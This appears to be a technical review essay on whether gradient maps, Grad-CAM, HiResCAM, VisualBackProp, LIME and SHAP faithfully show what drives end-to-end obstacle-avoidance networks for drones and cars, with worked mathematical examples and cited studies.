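# Do saliency maps, LIME and SHAP show what drives a vision model's obstacle-avoidance decision?

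## Avoidance models and what an explanation of one must show

An obstacle-avoidance model is a trained neural network that takes colour or depth images and outputs a command meant to keep a vehicle or robot clear of obstacles. The command is one or more numbers, such as a forward speed, a turn rate or a list of points to travel through. Engineers train these networks on recordings of human drivers or by trial and error in simulation. Training sets the network's weights, which can number in the millions, and an engineer can learn very little from reading them about why the network produced a particular command.

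Post-hoc attribution methods are one way to investigate what drives a trained network's decision. They score each part of an input by its contribution to one output and display the scores over the image as a heat map, also called an attribution map. Saliency maps get their scores from the network's gradients or internal activations. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs on many altered copies of the image, and SHAP uses a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The bright regions on these maps may not be the ones the network relies on, and this is hard to determine partly because "relies on" can mean several things.

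### Three kinds of avoidance model

Older self-driving systems chain together separate programs for detecting objects, locating the car and planning a route, so after a mistake an engineer can find the program at fault. In an end-to-end system, one network makes the main driving decisions, and it has few intermediate results to inspect (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*). The avoidance models relevant here are end-to-end and come in roughly three sizes.

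*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) describes a small avoidance model trained in simulation to fly a quadrotor drone to a goal among scattered stones. The model receives a depth image, in which each pixel holds a distance, and six numbers: the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal, the angle between the drone's heading and the goal, two speeds and the current turn rate. It outputs a forward speed, a climb speed and a turn rate ten times a second.

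*Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) examines PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that takes a single image of the road and outputs a single steering value. This value is the inverse of the turning radius, so it goes to zero on a straight road, where the radius would go to infinity. PilotNet's task is mostly lane keeping, and it mainly has to avoid other cars and the edge of the road.

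Recent car planners have more inputs and outputs. The three planners studied in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) each turn images from six cameras around the car into a planned trajectory, a series of future positions. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner of the same type that plans three seconds ahead. Many of these planners also receive the car's own speed, acceleration and heading, known as ego status.

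### From pixels to a command

All of these networks process images with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image, five by five in PilotNet's first three convolutional layers and three by three in its last two. At each position, it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds up the products. The sums form a usually coarser grid, called a feature map, whose values are high where the image resembles the pattern in the weights. Each layer produces many feature maps. The next layer takes them as input, so its maps respond to combinations of patterns over larger patches of the original image. Training sets the weights, so engineers don't choose which features, such as tree trunks or kerbs, each map responds to.

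The later layers turn the feature maps into a command. PilotNet uses three fully connected layers for this, meaning that every value in one layer feeds into every value in the next. Bojarski and colleagues intended these layers to act as the steering controller, but they add that end-to-end training leaves no hard boundary between feature extraction and steering. An engineer therefore cannot count on finding a specific place in the network that represents "obstacle ahead".

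The drone network reduces each final feature map to its average before combining it with the six state numbers. The average records how strongly a pattern occurs across the whole image but not where it occurs, so the network can tell a stone on the left from a stone on the right only if different maps respond to them. The car planners add an intermediate stage that merges the camera features into a grid representing the surroundings from above. In many designs, the car's speed enters at this stage or just after it.

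### Three questions behind one heat map

Suppose a drone approaching a tree turns right, and the attribution map highlights the tree. The map could be read as support for a claim about pixels, that changing the highlighted ones would change the turn rate. It could also be read as support for a claim about concepts, that the network has learned to recognise trees, or a claim about the world, that the drone would have flown straight on without the tree. Any of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

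Attribution methods compute something close to the claim about pixels, which has two versions that Yang and colleagues distinguish for trajectories. A set of image regions is sufficient if the planner produces nearly the same trajectory when given only those regions, with a filler value everywhere else. It is necessary if removing those regions changes the trajectory a lot. They measure both by the distance between the original trajectory and the one produced from the altered image, and they warn that either measure alone can mislead. Regions that are sufficient but not necessary may be redundant background, and removing a region may change the trajectory only because the hole it leaves in the image disrupts the planner.

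The claim about concepts needs more than one map. A pixel's score doesn't identify the feature the network responded to. If a tree trunk is bright on the map, the network could be responding to trees, to dark vertical stripes, or to any sudden jump in depth. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes attribution for a single input from explanations of a model's overall strategy and from explanations in terms of higher-level concepts. It also notes that a large collection of single-input maps can serve as raw material for a summary over a whole dataset. Producing that summary requires further analysis, which can go wrong in its own ways.

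Removing a real tree also removes its shadow, exposes the ground behind it and changes every image the drone records afterwards. Painting grey over the tree's pixels does none of this. It also produces an image unlike any the network was trained on, so the network's response may be due as much to the grey patch as to the missing tree.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model's output depends on, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) draw this distinction for language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and it applies to vision models with little change.

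A drone's network could learn to react to shadows instead of trees if it is trained on colour images in which every tree casts a dark shadow on the ground. (Depth images don't show shadows.) The shadow would then be a spurious cue, an image feature that accompanied the correct command in training but was not the reason the command was correct. A map centred on the tree would be plausible, because it would look right to almost anyone, but unfaithful, because the network is reacting to the shadow. An operator who trusted the map would have no warning that the drone might fail to avoid trees on an overcast day.

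Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could tell by looking whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the map. They also rule out using labels that people provide. This excludes a natural check in robotics, which is to measure how much of the map falls inside hand-drawn boxes around the obstacles. If a drone hits a wire because its network never responded to the wire, a faithful map will not highlight the wire, so it will score worse on this check even though it is correct.

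An explanation can also be useful to people without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would do better with this system because the highlights differ between right and wrong answers, even though they have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

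*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to claim faithfulness while its ground truth remains an open question. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation simplifies the model and must lose some detail. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. This graded standard seems more useful for obstacle avoidance, where an engineer is concerned with one drone and a limited range of scenes. Applying it still requires a way to measure faithfulness, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes current measures as proxies that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

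### Why a command is harder to explain than a class label

Most attribution research developed around image classifiers. Asking why a classifier chose "cat" implies a contrast with "not cat", and a threshold separates the two. A controller's output, such as a turn rate of 12 degrees per second, has no such threshold. Letzgus and colleagues argue that the person asking must state a reference value, and that the attribution scores should then divide up the difference between the output and that reference in the output's own units. In their example, two bidders at an auction offer 1,100 and 900. Each accounts for roughly half of the result when measured against a price of zero, but only the higher bidder contributes anything when measured against a base price of 1,000. They therefore discourage applying classification methods unchanged to continuous outputs.

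In He and colleagues' drone study, the reference input is a depth image without obstacles, with the goal straight ahead and the drone at rest. The network's command for that input is a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second and a right turn of 4.15 degrees per second. Every score for the turn rate is therefore relative to this slight right turn, though most people looking at the map would assume it is relative to flying straight.

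Commands can also be positive or negative. Hiding the most important features of a classifier's input should lower the probability of the class. *BEExAI* (2024) points out that hiding them can raise or lower a continuous output, and that positive and negative contributions can offset each other. For example, a drone may fly straight between two trees because one contributes a strong left turn to the command and the other an equally strong right turn. The turn rate is then near zero even though it depends heavily on both trees, and removing either one would make the drone swerve.

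The same scene is a problem for heat maps in general. Jacovi and Goldberg report, without endorsing it, the assumption behind using heat maps as explanations, which is that parts of the input contribute independently. A gap between two trees doesn't fit this assumption, because it exists only when both trees are there. Free space also matters to a controller as much as obstacles do, because the drone has to turn towards something. A map that highlights open ground may therefore be faithful even though it looks like a mistake.

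Inputs other than images can also drive a model's decision. At the start of one of He and colleagues' flights, their method attributed the drone's turn to the goal angle rather than the image. Non-image inputs can matter even more in car planners. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave a planner called VAD blank images from every camera. On nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, its average distance from the human driver's path rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres, although its object detection failed completely. When they restored the images and set the speed input to zero, the average distance was 6.16 metres.

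The speed result alone would prove little, since any planner needs the car's speed to predict where it will be in three seconds. The blank-image result is stronger evidence, with two reservations. First, error against the human path does not directly measure how far the plan moved, and the rate at which planned paths ran into the kerb rose from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent. Second, the recordings are easy, since about 74 per cent of nuScenes is straight driving. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, had already matched camera-based planners on this dataset with a network that received no images. Li and colleagues objected that this network's input included the car's recorded past path, but they still got an error of 0.35 metres after removing it. Tang and colleagues later repeated the zero-speed test with their own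 version of VAD, and its error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres. In a simulator where the planner controlled the car, its driving score fell from 44 to 15.

Software commonly rescales a heat map so that its brightest point always has the same value, as Bojarski and colleagues do with PilotNet's maps. Some part of the image, such as a lead car or a lane marking, will therefore look bright even when the image as a whole hardly affects the command.

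Finally, an avoidance model's command affects the next image it receives, unlike a classifier's answer. Tampuu and colleagues describe how a model that drifts from the lane centre receives views that its human teacher never produced, and how small differences in output grow because each output affects the next input. A map may therefore be entirely faithful to the last frame before a crash but fail to explain the crash, if the command that caused it came two seconds earlier.

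### What different kinds of evidence can show

Nobody can read directly from a trained network how much its decision depends on a tree, so every assessment of a map's accuracy is indirect. A derivation from a method's formulas shows what its scores mean for any network and can prove that the method will miss a certain kind of dependence, but not how often this happens on real flights. Maps published alongside a drone or car model show that the method runs and produces readable pictures. On their own, they are little evidence of what the model relies on, since readers judge them by eye.

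Experiments with a known answer are a stricter test than judging whether a map looks right. If an experimenter builds a network that cannot use the sky, any map that marks the sky is wrong. However, a network built for this test may not resemble one used in flight. Experimenters can also remove or shift parts of the image given to the deployed network. This directly tests whether those pixels affect its decision, but the altered images are unnatural.

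Testing the claim about the world requires changing the scene itself, ideally in closed loop, where the model's actions affect what it sees next. Open-loop tests, which compare outputs on recorded images, are a poor substitute. Tampuu and colleagues cite an experiment with 45 driving models in which squared error on recordings had a correlation of only 0.39 with actual driving success.

Yang and colleagues examine whether maps look different before a failure, using planned trajectories that would hit something. Such a difference would be useful for building a warning system, but it would not show that the bright regions drove the model's decision. Similarly, Jacovi and Goldberg's random punctuation could help people spot wrong answers without showing how the model reached them.

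## Gradient maps and Grad-CAM, how they are computed and what they guarantee

Every operation between an avoidance model's image and its command has a known formula, so software can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the command would change if one pixel changed slightly. Training uses gradients to adjust a network's weights, and most saliency maps apply the same kind of calculation to the image's pixels. These maps' guarantees are mathematical and hold for any network of the right form, but several are narrower than a user might assume from looking at the map.

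### The plain gradient map

Let F(x) be one command, such as a turn rate in degrees per second, that a network produces for the image x. The plain gradient map gives pixel i the score

$$S_i = \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

To compute a gradient map, software first runs the network forward to get the command. It then works backwards through the layers, combining their rates of change, until it reaches the pixels. One backward pass gives the scores of all the pixels. Many implementations display only the absolute values, which hides whether a small increase in a pixel's value would raise or lower the command.

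If a pixel in a depth image scores 2, moving that point one centimetre further away would raise the turn rate by about 0.02 degrees per second. The score measures only the effect of a tiny change to that one pixel, so it doesn't show the pixel's share of the current turn rate or what would happen if a whole tree disappeared.

A common variant multiplies each gradient by the pixel's value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the network must be linear for these products to satisfy completeness, meaning that they add up to the output minus the baseline output. The variant also inflates the scores of distant objects in depth images, where larger values mean greater distances. With equal gradients, a wall 20 metres away scores ten times as high as a tree 2 metres away.

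Plain gradients do have two useful guarantees. First, a pixel scores zero if the command does not depend on it at all, a property that *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls the dummy axiom. Second, two networks that give the same output for every input get the same map, even if their internal computations differ. This property, called implementation invariance, matters because training can end at different weights that produce the same behaviour. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows that some popular alternatives lack this property. One is DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and underlies the version of SHAP that He and colleagues used on their drone.

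Gradient maps of images also tend to look like white noise. SmoothGrad produces a cleaner map by adding random noise to many copies of the image and averaging their gradients. Sarpong and Commey show that the average of the signed gradients is the exact gradient of a different function, the network's output averaged over the noise. The map therefore describes a smoothed version of the controller, and the amount of smoothing depends on the noise level the user chose. If the software averages absolute values instead, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed network.

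### Saturation

Gradients can also miss the main cause of a command. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Suppose a function has one input, x. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the baseline is x = 0 and the actual input is x = 2, the output has risen by 1, and x must be responsible because it is the only input. But the function is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and the gradient method attributes none of the change to x. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0.

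In an avoidance model, x might be how much of the view a tree fills, and the output might be the turn rate as a fraction of the drone's maximum. Once the tree is close, the drone is already turning as hard as it can, so a slightly larger tree would not change the turn rate. The gradient map is then dark over the tree, even though the drone would not be turning without it. When software rescales the map, other pixels with small but nonzero gradients become the brightest. Commands usually have limits, and a model is most likely to reach them in an emergency manoeuvre, which is also when an engineer would most want an explanation.

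### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs this by collecting gradients on the way from a baseline image x′ to the actual image x. The score of pixel i is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In practice, software goes from the baseline image to the actual image in small steps, blending the two, and computes the gradient at each step. It then averages the gradients and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's actual value minus its baseline value. Sundararajan and colleagues needed between 20 and 300 gradient calculations per image.

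In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and 0 from x = 1 to x = 2, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′). At each point on the path, the command's rate of change is the sum of every pixel's gradient multiplied by how fast that pixel is changing. Adding up these changes along the path gives F(x) − F(x′), and each pixel's portion of that total is its score. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this property, called completeness, especially desirable when people use a network's output as a number, such as an insurance premium. The same reasoning applies to a speed or turn rate.

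Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. Any smooth path from x′ to x gives the same sum, though individual pixels can score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path by proving that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. Methods that average over several paths can also meet this condition, including the game-theoretic rule behind SHAP. Suppose a controller bases its speed on the smaller of two distance readings, min(x₁, x₂), and the readings are 1 and 3 with a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first reading, while the game-theoretic rule gives half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one result seems somewhat subjective.

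The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ with both inputs equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each input 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second 1. Both results correctly account for the same output, relative to different baselines. In the first case, each input scores 1/2, but setting either one to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0, so a score does not measure the effect of removing an input.

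The usual baseline for images is black. The formula multiplies by $x_i - x_i'$, so a black pixel always scores zero, even if the network relies on it. If a steering network swerved to avoid a black car, the black parts of the car would score zero. A black baseline makes even less sense for a depth image, where a distance of zero everywhere represents a surface pressed against the camera.

The obstacle-free depth image that He and colleagues used as a reference makes more physical sense, but with Integrated Gradients it would have the opposite weakness. Open space in the actual image would have nearly the same values as in the baseline, so it would score close to zero even if the network steered toward gaps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that users can interpret the scores as shares of the output itself. For steering, this doesn't identify a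 single baseline, because a clear straight road and a symmetrical gap between two obstacles can both produce a steering value of zero.

The images along the path can also cause problems, because a half-faded photograph of a road is unlike anything in the training data. Sarpong and Commey note that training does not constrain the network's gradients there. Some variants average over baselines drawn from the training data or start from a blurred copy of the image. These choices change how the method divides the credit, and completeness alone is not enough to determine which division is best.

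Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not find an experiment that separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving network or an unnatural test image. Axioms rule out methods with specific defects without needing such an experiment. The remaining methods can still disagree, and Sarpong and Commey argue that which one is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers.

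### Whether the gradient can change while the output stays the same

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, raise a different objection, which concerns classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score $f_c(x)$ for each class c, and a final step called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

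Adding the same function g(x) to every raw score multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so the classifier's probabilities stay the same for every image. But the gradient of each raw score changes by the gradient of g, and g can be almost anything. Two classifiers with identical predictions can therefore have completely different gradient maps, and nothing in the training data favors one over the other. This objection applies when the map explains a raw score, which is the usual practice, but not when it uses the gradient of a probability or of the difference between two raw scores, because g cancels in both.

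A network that outputs a turn rate has no softmax to cancel g(x), so adding g(x) to the output changes how the drone flies. Two such networks that produce the same command for every possible image must also have the same gradients, so the argument does not apply in its original form. It still applies to a driving model that uses softmax to choose among steering bins or candidate trajectories, if the map explains the raw score of the chosen option.

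A weaker version of the problem remains for continuous commands, because a network in use receives only some of the possible images. Suppose part of a drone's body always appears in one corner of its depth image at a distance of 0.3 metres. Adding 50 × (x − 0.3) to the turn rate, where x is one pixel in that corner, would change nothing in flight, because x is always 0.3. But it would add 50 to the pixel's gradient and could make the corner the brightest part of the map. The gradient would correctly measure the effect of changing the pixel, even though the pixel never changes in flight. Integrated Gradients would attribute nothing to the added term if the baseline also had 0.3 at that pixel. With an all-zero baseline, the pixel's score would rise by 15.

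Ordinary training does not prevent such terms, because it corrects only the commands for the training images. People can also exploit this. According to Sarpong and Commey, researchers have documented manipulations that produce arbitrary attribution maps while barely changing the prediction.

### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM works on one of the network's convolutional layers instead of the pixels. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) use the last one because they expect its feature maps to represent more meaningful patterns while still recording where those patterns occur. The method needs only a differentiable output, so it can be applied to a turn rate as well as a class score.

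Call the feature maps $A^1, A^2$ and so on, each a grid of Z cells. Grad-CAM runs the image through the network and computes the gradient of the command with respect to every cell. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get a single weight for that map. It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

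The averaging step can put credit in the wrong place. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, propose leaving it out and multiplying each cell by its own gradient:

$$L_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k}\odot A^k$$

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give different results for a network with a single feature map of two cells. Suppose both cells have an activation of 1, and the output layer multiplies the first by 2 and the second by 0. The output is 2 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 2, and the second cell has no effect on it. The gradients are (2, 0). Grad-CAM averages them to 1, multiplies both activations by 1, and so marks both cells equally. HiResCAM gives (2, 0), which is what each cell contributed to the output.

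With other values for the same two cells, averaging can do more than spread credit too widely. This table shows the maps before negative values are set to zero.

| Activations | Output weights | Output | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| (3, 1) | (2, −2) | 4 | (0, 0) | (6, −2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

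In the second row, Grad-CAM marks only the cell that has no effect. The third row is the most worrying for steering. A feature map that detects obstacles should steer the vehicle right when the obstacle is on the left and left when it is on the right, so its output weights should have opposite signs on the two sides. These weights average to roughly zero, so Grad-CAM would largely discount the feature map that matters most.

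In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) found that Grad-CAM highlighted part of an image that a trained classifier could not use. They attribute this to Grad-CAM giving each feature map a single weight. Several later variants, including Grad-CAM++ and ScoreCAM, also use one weight per map, but HiResCAM does not.

Draelos and Carin also compared the two methods on two image classifiers. Grad-CAM's maps differed from the contributions the classifiers actually computed for all 20 object classes. HiResCAM's error was zero, as the proof guarantees. They then showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had produced which. For 18 of the 20 classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map to be the one focused on the object, even though Grad-CAM was the less faithful method.

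HiResCAM's guarantee holds only when the method uses the last convolutional layer and a single fully connected layer follows, because the output is then a weighted sum of the cells. PilotNet has three fully connected layers, and Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for such networks. A cell that the later layers ignore still gets a score of zero, because its gradient is zero. But the other scores may not equal the cells' contributions, because the later layers can saturate. For example, if they computed 1 − ReLU(1 − a) from a cell with activation a = 2, HiResCAM would give that cell a score of zero.

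Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree when the later layers receive only each feature map's average, as in the last row of the table. Changing any cell in a feature map by the same amount then has the same effect on the average, so every cell has the same gradient and Grad-CAM's averaging leaves the gradients unchanged. Draelos and Carin prove that the two methods are identical for networks with one fully connected layer after the averages. The same reasoning applies to networks with any number of layers after the averages, including He and colleagues' drone network.

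Grad-CAM's averaging would therefore not assign credit to the wrong places for that drone, although saturation could still distort the weights. A bright patch on the left would not mean that the later layers used its position, since they receive only the averages.

### Signed commands

Selvaraju and colleagues ended Grad-CAM with a ReLU to show only evidence for the chosen class, reasoning that negative regions probably belonged to other classes. A turn rate has no other classes, so if positive values mean turning right, the negative regions that the ReLU removes are the evidence for turning left.

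Suppose a tree on the left contributes 3 degrees per second to a drone's turn rate and a tree on the right contributes −8, so the drone turns left at 5 degrees per second. Even if the map has both values exactly right before the ReLU, the ReLU changes the −8 to 0. The finished map highlights the left-hand tree, which opposed the turn, and leaves out the right-hand tree, which caused it.

The same step affects maps of the forward-speed command. An obstacle that slows the drone has a negative effect on that command, so a standard Grad-CAM map would leave it out and highlight whatever made the drone go faster.

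The remedy is to explain the negated output as well. Selvaraju and colleagues do this for classifiers by reversing the gradient's sign to find regions that count against a class. In the example, this gives 0 for the left-hand tree and 8 for the right-hand one. The two maps need a shared brightness scale, because rescaling each map separately would make the contributions of 3 and 8 look equally strong. Alternatively, an engineer can skip the ReLU and use different colours for positive and negative values. The formulas for Integrated Gradients and HiResCAM also keep the signs. Taking absolute values keeps both trees visible but hides that they affected the output in opposite directions.

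### From a coarse grid to the image

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM produce maps the same size as the layer they examine. For the two classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues used most, the last convolutional layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Software enlarges this grid to fit the photograph by interpolating between cells, which gives the map smooth outlines but adds no information about the network. On an image 224 pixels wide, each cell is 16 pixels wide, so a wire or thin branch can be much narrower than a cell. Interpolation also spreads the highlight around a tree past its edge into the open space beside it, where a drone would have to fly.

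Draelos and Carin consider stretching acceptable because convolutional networks typically preserve spatial relationships, so a cell at the top left of the grid responds to the top left of the image. This is roughly true, but each cell also responds to pixels well outside the square it covers after stretching. In Taimeskhanov and colleagues' classifier, the later layers could not use the bottom 9 of the grid's 14 rows (64 per cent), but only the bottom 24 per cent of the image had no influence on the output, because cells in the upper rows also responded to pixels further down. Even a perfectly accurate score for a cell therefore gives only an approximate location in the image.

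Selvaraju and colleagues sharpen their Grad-CAM maps by multiplying them by the output of guided backpropagation, a pixel-level method that blocks negative signals during the backward pass. The crisp edges in the result come from guided backpropagation. Sarpong and Commey cite experiments in which guided backpropagation's maps looked much the same after researchers replaced the network's weights with random numbers.

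### VisualBackProp and the missing steering layers

NVIDIA's engineers wanted a method that was fast enough to run on the computer in their test car and that produced nearly pixel-level detail. The one they used on PilotNet, called VisualBackProp, does not compute gradients at all. Bojarski and colleagues assume that the important parts of the image are those where the feature maps have the highest activations. Their procedure has six steps:

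1. Average all the feature maps in each convolutional layer, which leaves one map per layer.
2. Enlarge the averaged map of the last layer to the size of the layer below it. This step reverses the geometry of the convolution, using the same grid size and spacing but with every weight set to 1, so it spreads each value over the patch it came from.
3. Multiply the enlarged map by the averaged map of the layer below to get an intermediate mask.
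4. Enlarge this mask to the size of the next layer down.
5. Multiply it by that layer's averaged map to get a new mask.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the mask is the size of the input image, then rescale its values to run from 0 to 1.

Because each multiplication brings in a finer grid, the result is much sharper than a stretched Grad-CAM map. A region has to be active at every level to stay bright, so a stretch of empty road that produces little activity in an early layer will be dark, even if the network uses the fact that it is empty.

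VisualBackProp never uses the network's output, although Bojarski and colleagues state that its mask shows which regions contribute most to that output. It uses activations from PilotNet's five convolutional layers and nothing from the three fully connected layers that turn them into a steering value. If an engineer set all the weights in the final layer to zero, PilotNet would steer by the same fixed amount whatever the camera recorded, and VisualBackProp would still produce the same maps. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that a pixel with no effect on the output scores zero. In the two-cell example, it would mark both cells because both are active, whatever the output weights are.

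The averaging in step 1 also depends on the scale of each feature map, which can change without affecting the steering. In a network that uses ReLU, an engineer could multiply the weights and bias that produce one feature map by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten. The steering would stay the same for every image, but that feature map would count ten times as much in VisualBackProp's average. Grad-CAM's map of that layer would not change, because the activations would be ten times larger and their gradients ten times smaller.

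VisualBackProp can still work well on a particular trained network. End-to-end training adjusts PilotNet's convolutional layers to reduce steering errors, so we can reasonably expect them to respond mostly to things that help with steering. Bojarski and colleagues tested this on PilotNet and found that shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering far more than shifting the rest of the image.

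## LIME and SHAP, how they are computed and what they guarantee

LIME and SHAP hide parts of an image, run the avoidance model on the altered copies and use the resulting commands to score each part. In their basic forms, neither needs the network's weights or gradients, so they work on any model that turns an image into a number. The scores depend heavily on what the user puts in place of the hidden parts.

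### How LIME scores an image

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating a complicated model with a simple linear one that only has to be accurate for inputs similar to the one in question. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe what the standard software does by default:

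1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring, similar pixels. Garreau and Mardaoui's photographs had about 60 each.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies. In each copy, every superpixel has a 50 per cent chance of disappearing, in which case its own average colour replaces it.
3. Run the model on every copy and record the output.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the more superpixels the copy keeps.
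5. Fit a linear model that predicts the output from which superpixels are present.
6. Highlight the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, usually five of them.

The fit in step 5 minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

Here $y_i$ is the command for copy i, $z_{ij}$ is 1 if that copy keeps superpixel j and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the copy's weight. The last term is a small penalty on large coefficients. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is the score of superpixel j. For a turn rate, showing only positive coefficients has the same drawback as Grad-CAM's ReLU.

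LIME spends most of its time running the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier of the time. If a drone issues ten commands per second, explaining every command with the default 1,000 copies would take 10,000 model runs per second.

### The fill colour and other settings

Filling a superpixel with its own average colour works badly on depth images. Suppose a tree trunk two metres away forms one superpixel. Every pixel in it has a value of about 2, so the average is also about 2. "Removing" the trunk therefore leaves the image almost unchanged, and LIME would give the trunk a score near zero even if the drone is turning because of it. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that this can happen to any important superpixel whose fill resembles the original. An engineer could fill the patch with a large distance instead,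 but that would be a guess about what is behind the tree.

The more the fill differs from the original pixels, the stranger the altered image. Ribeiro and colleagues filled hidden regions with grey. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) examined 100,000 altered copies from LIME runs on 200 photographs and found that the classifier's labels were heavily skewed towards classes such as jigsaw puzzle and maze. LIME had therefore fitted its linear model largely to the classifier's responses to grey patches. The paper also tested a version of LIME that fills the gaps with plausible scenery from a generative model. That version's maps changed much less than standard LIME's when the number of superpixels rose from 50 to 150.

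*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that LIME's coefficients are proportional to the gradient when the model is linear, but that poor parameter choices can also make LIME miss important features. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that hiding patches cannot explain a model that responds to a property of the whole image, such as a sepia tint, and that no linear model will fit well if the original model is highly non-linear even near the image being explained. They suggest reporting, with the explanation, how well the linear model fits the altered copies.

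### What Garreau and Mardaoui proved

Because LIME draws its copies at random, two runs on the same image can give different scores. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the scores approach fixed values as the number of copies grows, provided the model's output is bounded. The number of copies their proof requires grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, where ν controls how quickly the weights fall as superpixels disappear. At the default ν of 0.25, the exponential factor is about 6 × 10²⁷. The proof therefore does not cover a run with 1,000 copies, although the scores in their tests on handwritten digits came close to the predicted values.

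The limiting score is easiest to interpret when all copies have equal weight:

$$\beta_j = 2\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j=1]-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)$$

This equals the average output of copies that keep superpixel j minus the average output of copies that remove it. A superpixel that never affects the output therefore scores zero. LIME's scores for a sum of two models are the sum of its scores for each model, apart from sampling noise and the effect of the penalty.

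For a linear model, LIME's score for a superpixel is the sum over its pixels of each pixel's coefficient times the difference between the pixel's value and the fill. Integrated Gradients gives the same score if the fill is the baseline and the pixel scores are summed within each superpixel. To test how well the two methods agree on real networks, Garreau and Mardaoui compared the five highest-scoring superpixels from each. The number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on at least one was 0.99 for a very simple network and 0.35 for InceptionV3, against about 0.05 for a random choice.

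They also studied a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1 and the others score 0, as they should. If the shape spans p superpixels, each of them scores about $1/2^{p-1}$ when the weights are nearly equal. With five superpixels, each scores about 1/16, so their scores add up to only about 5/16, although the output is 1. LIME's scores therefore do not satisfy completeness, and an obstacle can look less important because the software cut it into more pieces.

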